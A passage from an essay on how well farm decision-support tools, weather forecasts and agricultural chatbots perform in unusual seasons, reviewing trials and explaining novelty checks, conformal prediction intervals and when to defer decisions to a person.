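A fair comparison would test growers and a tool on the same fields and measure the results, but most studies of spraying use an easier method. For example, *Forecasting severe grape downy mildew attacks using machine learning* compares the sprays a model would have recommended in Bordeaux vineyards with those growers reported in surveys. Waiting to spray until the predicted probability of a severe attack exceeded 50% would have cut treatments by 53% compared with the 2010 survey and 63% compared with the 2013 one.

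This is a calculation, not a field trial, so it doesn't show how much mildew the growers would have had. The 50% threshold is also hard to defend, because by the orchard rule it is right only if spraying costs half as much as the damage it prevents. If spraying costs a tenth as much as the damage, the grower should start spraying at 10%, which would save fewer sprays.

Two more recent studies of AI tools for maize diseases compare the tools with no treatment. In *Artificial intelligence–Driven detection and decision support system*, plots treated on the tool's advice yielded 7.8 tonnes per hectare and untreated plots 2.3. But the treated plots' seed also had a fungicide coating, which must have been applied before the tool had any disease to detect. *Integrating deep learning and field validation into a decision support system* reports 35% more grain and concludes that such tools can substantially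 outperform spraying by the calendar. Its field comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the other plots weren't sprayed. A farmer's own judgement might have done as well as either tool.

Farm management contests are a better way to compare irrigation and nitrogen decisions. KSU-TAPS's *2025 Farm Management Competition Report* describes one at Colby, Kansas, where 24 teams each managed four randomly placed plots per crop. The teams chose the amount and timing of water and fertiliser, and university staff carried out their decisions. But each team also picked a commercial sensor system, so the contest compares tool-assisted teams only with one another. The organisers could add a team that always followed a tool's advice.

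They would need to compare yields and input use as well as profit. Burr's *Testing Ag Performance Solutions (UNL-TAPS)* reports that results at the first contest of this kind in Nebraska ranged from a profit of $147 per acre to a loss of $149, and that most of the difference came from how the teams sold their grain.

None of these studies was designed to compare people with tools in an extreme season. At Colby, less than two inches of rain fell in April and May 2025, but showers then came fairly regularly until late August.

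### What a monsoon forecast changed in Telangana

The best evidence on farmers' judgement comes from a 2022 trial in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes the design. Researchers first asked all the farmers when they expected the monsoon. They then gave a monsoon forecast to 497 households in 100 villages about 40 days ahead, offered insurance to 248 households in 50 villages, and gave neither to 495 households in the other 100 villages.

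The farmers' average expectation was close to the date the monsoon arrived in 2022, but individuals disagreed by weeks. The monsoon came at about its usual time that year, so an average guess based on past years was bound to do well. In a very late year, most of the guesses would be too early, and the village's average would be a poor forecast.

The forecast moved farmers' expectations 27% closer to the predicted date. Those who had expected an earlier monsoon, and so a longer season, cut the land they farmed by 22%. Those who had expected a later one farmed 21% more. (Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, gave the second figure as 15% in an earlier summary of their trial.)

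The forecast's effect on their earnings is less clear. J-PAL reports that farm profits fell by about $341 for the farmers who cut back and rose by about $493 for those who expanded, but both estimates are imprecise. The farmers who cut back may still have been better off. Burlig and colleagues report that this group's debts halved and its net savings rose by more than $560, partly because it earned more from other businesses. Among everyone who received the forecast, food consumption per person was 7% higher than in the comparison villages.

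Insurance worked differently. It encouraged farmers with overly optimistic expectations to invest more, because it reduced their risk without correcting their beliefs.

Severe floods hit the study area that season, and the link between investment and profit was clear only when the researchers excluded the flooded farms. The forecast predicted the monsoon's timing, so it gave no protection against the floods. The trial covered a single year in which the forecast was correct, so it couldn't measure how much farmers lose when the forecast is wrong. Tests on the past fifty years suggest that it is right about 73% of the time. At that rate, a farmer who acts on it every year comes out ahead unless a wrong forecast costs more than 2.7 times (0.73 ÷ 0.27) what a right one earns.

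### Other forecast trials

The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that forecasts changed farmers' behaviour in five of the six randomized trials that tested this. In Pakistan, for example, farmers were less likely to irrigate or spray when heavy rain was forecast. Four trials estimated gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. The commission isn't a neutral judge, because its secretariat is at a University of Chicago lab that helped with India's forecasts.

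The one trial with no effect was in Maharashtra, where farmers received up to a hundred messages a month, including market prices and crop advice, and may not have noticed the forecasts. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a 2025 trial of delivery methods in Odisha. It compared 1,007 farmers in areas that got the monsoon forecast by voice call and text with 1,051 in areas that got only the text.

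A company press release, *Tomorrow.io, TomorrowNow.org, and One Acre Fund Boost Kenyan Farmers’ Yields by 12%* (Peters, 2025), makes a larger claim based on a randomized trial with nearly 10,000 farmers. Tomorrow.io supplied the forecasts, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Farmers also learn from a service's mistakes. Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, studied a voice-call rain forecast for more than 27,000 coffee farmers in Karnataka. Farmers were 15% less likely to answer the next call after a false alarm (for example, 51 of every 100 would answer instead of 60). The drop was larger among farmers without working irrigation, who had more to lose from missing a good forecast. The drop was about a third smaller among farmers whose early forecasts had been accurate.

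### Why farmers ignore advice

Farmers sometimes ignore a tool because they can't do what it recommends. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 800 users of five farm chatbots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Among those who hadn't applied the advice, half said they couldn't get or afford what they needed. A third of all users didn't find the information easy to understand. That share could be higher among typical smallholders, because 30% of those surveyed had a university degree or similar qualification.

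Advice may also be for the wrong place. Surendra and colleagues describe a website whose forecast for Somwarpet, in Karnataka's coffee-growing region, came from an airport in the neighbouring state of Kerala. A farmer would have been right to ignore that forecast after it failed a few times.

*The Potential for Decision Support Tools* cites a survey in which 73% of agronomists but only 46% of growers used a bulletin of pest forecasts for British vegetable growers. Among the options in the survey, users most often said that the bulletin helped them decide where and when to check their fields. This use suits unusual seasons well, because a wrong forecast then leads to an unnecessary field check rather than an unnecessary spray.

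### Farm chatbots and missing facts

Chatbots could help many farmers who rarely see an adviser, but they often leave out what an expert would say. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) broke experts' answers to questions from Bihar into single facts, such as a fertiliser dose with its date. GPT-4o Mini, a small language model from 2024, included 26.2% of these facts in its answers. After further training on expert-checked facts, it included 50.3%.

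The paper also reports that F1, which combines this share with precision (the share of the chatbot's facts that match the experts'), rose from 37.2% to 51.8%. If F1 was calculated from the overall figures, precision fell from about 64% to 53%, so the retrained model gave more of the experts' facts but also more that they hadn't listed. Some of those extra facts may have been correct. Newer and larger models may do better. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for unusual weather.

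Choosing training questions by how often farmers ask them could leave a chatbot less able to answer questions about unusual weather. Singh and colleagues prioritized the roughly 20% of question types that make up 70% of what farmers ask. This is efficient in an ordinary year, but questions about an unprecedented flood would belong to the rarer types. The developers partly made up for this by also sending reviewers new or ambiguous questions, along with answers in which the model had low confidence.

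Expert review has limits too. Singh and colleagues' reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on doses but less often on timing under local conditions, and timing is what a farmer most needs to know in unusual weather.

Collis and colleagues give the example of a bean farmer in Kenya's Embu County who asks a chatbot when to plant because the rains are late. The chatbot looks up a weather forecast, finds planting advice and calendars for beans, and answers within 5 to 8 seconds. This is better than repeating the usual planting date. But the advice it finds comes from earlier seasons, and the example doesn't show whether the answer would be right.

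Tests with drought questions have been small. *AgroAskAI* (2025) compares a farm assistant with ChatGPT on 20 inputs. It reports that 16 of the assistant's answers offered both small- and large-scale solutions, and that 9 of ChatGPT's took the farm's conditions into account. These counts measure whether an answer covers a subject, not whether it is correct.

Some developers write explicit rules for when a system should withhold all or part of an answer. *KrishokTech* (2026) describes a Bengali system that asks for the crop if a treatment question doesn't name one, asks for confirmation if the text and photo show different crops, and deletes any dose its sources don't support. These rules don't cover unusual weather. If a farmer named the crop, sent a matching photo and asked when to sow after an unprecedented flood, none of the three rules would stop the system from answering.

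*Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes a broader rule that treats extreme weather as high-risk. Before answering, the system would check whether it has enough evidence, and if not, it would refuse or refer the question to a person. Language models can't be relied on to do this unprompted. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that even models trained to reason step by step fail on unanswerable questions.

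### Measuring distance from past seasons

Software can check for unfamiliar conditions before it gives advice. The simplest check is whether each input is within its past range, but a compound event can pass it. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a check that looks at the inputs together. It rescales them to a common unit, the standard deviation, and gives more weight to those that matter more to the model. It then calculates

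dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training point ÷ average distance between training points

The method sets the limit by calculating the index for each training point with that point's own group held out, then taking the highest value that isn't an outlier. Conditions with an index at or below that limit form the model's area of applicability, where its error in cross-validation (tests on held-out groups) should be a fair guide to its accuracy.

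Suppose a model uses summer heat and rain, equally weighted, and has data from five past seasons. In standard deviations from the mean, the seasons' heat values were −1.4, −0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and their rain values were the reverse, so hot summers were always dry. Neighbouring seasons are √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99 apart, and the average distance between all pairs is 1.98. Each season's index is 0.99 ÷ 1.98 = 0.5, which becomes the limit.

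| New season | Heat | Rain | Each input within its past range? | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and wet | 1.4 | 1.4 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Hotter and drier than any before | 2.1 | −2.1 | No | 0.5 |

The index flags the hot, wet season that the range check misses, but it does not flag the record-breaking drought, because that season is no further from its nearest neighbour than past seasons were from theirs. A system should therefore use both checks.

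The weights can also hide a problem. If the model gives rain a tenth of the weight it gives heat, the index of the hot, wet season falls to 0.2 and the season passes the check. The model could easily weight them this way because heat and rain always moved together in the record. Neither check would have caught the error in Malawi.

### Disagreement and prediction intervals

Disagreement between models of different types is another warning sign. In the earlier heat example, a tree, a straight line and two kinds of neural network would all predict about 8 tonnes per hectare after 30 hot degree-days. At 100, their forecasts ranged from 4.0 to 8.5 tonnes, a clear sign that something was wrong. Three random forests would probably have agreed on about 7.3 tonnes, because they extrapolate in the same way. Even agreement between models of different types is weak reassurance, since the true harvest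 in that example could be 2.2 tonnes, below every forecast.

A system can also show its uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the harvest with a stated probability. Conformal prediction is a popular way to calculate one because it works with any model. Suppose a model has predicted the harvest for 19 past seasons that weren't used to fit it. When its 19 errors are sorted from smallest to largest, the 18th is 1.2 tonnes per hectare. If the model now forecasts 8 tonnes per hectare, the 90% interval is 6.8 to 9.2.

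The guarantee depends on how the new season's error ranks among all 20 errors. If the new season is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the chance that it is among the 18 smallest is 18 ÷ 20 = 90%. Under distribution shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. In a drought worse than any in the other 19 seasons, the new error will probably be the largest, and the interval will probably miss the harvest.

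Statisticians can correct for some shifts in weather by giving more weight to past seasons that resemble the new one. This requires estimating how much more common such seasons have become, and assumes that the crop still responds to weather in the same way. A novel event has no similar past seasons to weight.

Even without a shift, the 90% coverage rate is an average over all seasons. If one season in ten is a drought, the intervals could miss the harvest in every drought and still be right 90% of the time. Growers should ask how often the intervals were right in past droughts, although there may have been too few droughts to give a firm answer.

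### What deferral costs

Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a novelty check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The system then refers 40 wrong and 95 right recommendations to a person, so about 70% of the referrals are unnecessary. If most referrals are fine, advisers may stop looking closely, much as the coffee farmers answered fewer calls after a false alarm.

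In an extreme season the check may flag every farmer at once, which would overload advisers, as it would the supervisors of farm robots. Collis and colleagues note that Kenya has fewer than one public adviser for every 1,000 farmers. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 cases would take one adviser about four working weeks. It would be quicker for an agronomist to visit a few fields and record one message for everyone affected. That helps with a shared problem such as a flood, but not if each farm needs different advice.

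Waiting for an answer also uses up time the farmer may need to act. Ama Krushi's limit of 48 hours is fast enough for many pests, but in the earlier heatwave example, a wait that long would take up nearly half of the four and a half days before the maize needed water. It is also far longer than the 75 minutes the grower had on the frost night.

People can also lose the skill that the system relies on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation takes away routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, with less practice for handling them. A grower who has followed an irrigation app for ten years may no longer be able to tell by feel when soil is too dry for maize. Making some ordinary decisions without the app would preserve that skill, though a few of those decisions would be slightly worse.

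Deferring to an adviser achieves little if the adviser looks at the same faulty data. If a gauge stopped recording halfway through a storm, an adviser who checks the water balance on a screen will also conclude that the field is dry. The system should instead ask for new evidence, such as a photo of the field or a spadeful of soil from beside the probe.

### Which decisions need a person

Asking a person is worthwhile if

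(system's chance of error − person's chance of error) × loss that can't be undone > cost of asking and waiting

In a novel event, nobody knows either chance of error, but the cost of asking and the loss from an error are easier to estimate. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest reduction in the chance of error that would justify asking. The table uses invented amounts per hectare.

| Decision | Loss that can't be undone | Cost of asking and waiting | Improvement needed, in percentage points |
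|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigate today or tomorrow, early in the season | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Sow after the first monsoon rain | 240 | 15 | 6 |
| Protect blossom from frost, with the grower asked at dusk | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Protect blossom from frost, with no answer until morning | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 |

Early in the season, a grower can mostly make up for a wrong irrigation decision the next day, so the system can act alone unless a person is far more likely to be right. At flowering, a day's delay in watering can do permanent damage, so a person may need to make the same decision. A false start to the rains can kill sown seed, while waiting a day for advice does little harm, so sowing decisions should go to a person even if that person is only slightly more reliable than the system.

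The two frost rows involve the same crop and loss, but the last one assumes a 40% chance that a damaging frost comes before anyone answers, so waiting costs 4,000 on average. The system should consult the grower at dusk, while there is time to look at the buds and choose the temperature at which protection should start. If conditions change during the night and nobody answers, it should start the wind machine, because an unnecessary run wastes some fuel and a missed frost can destroy the whole crop.
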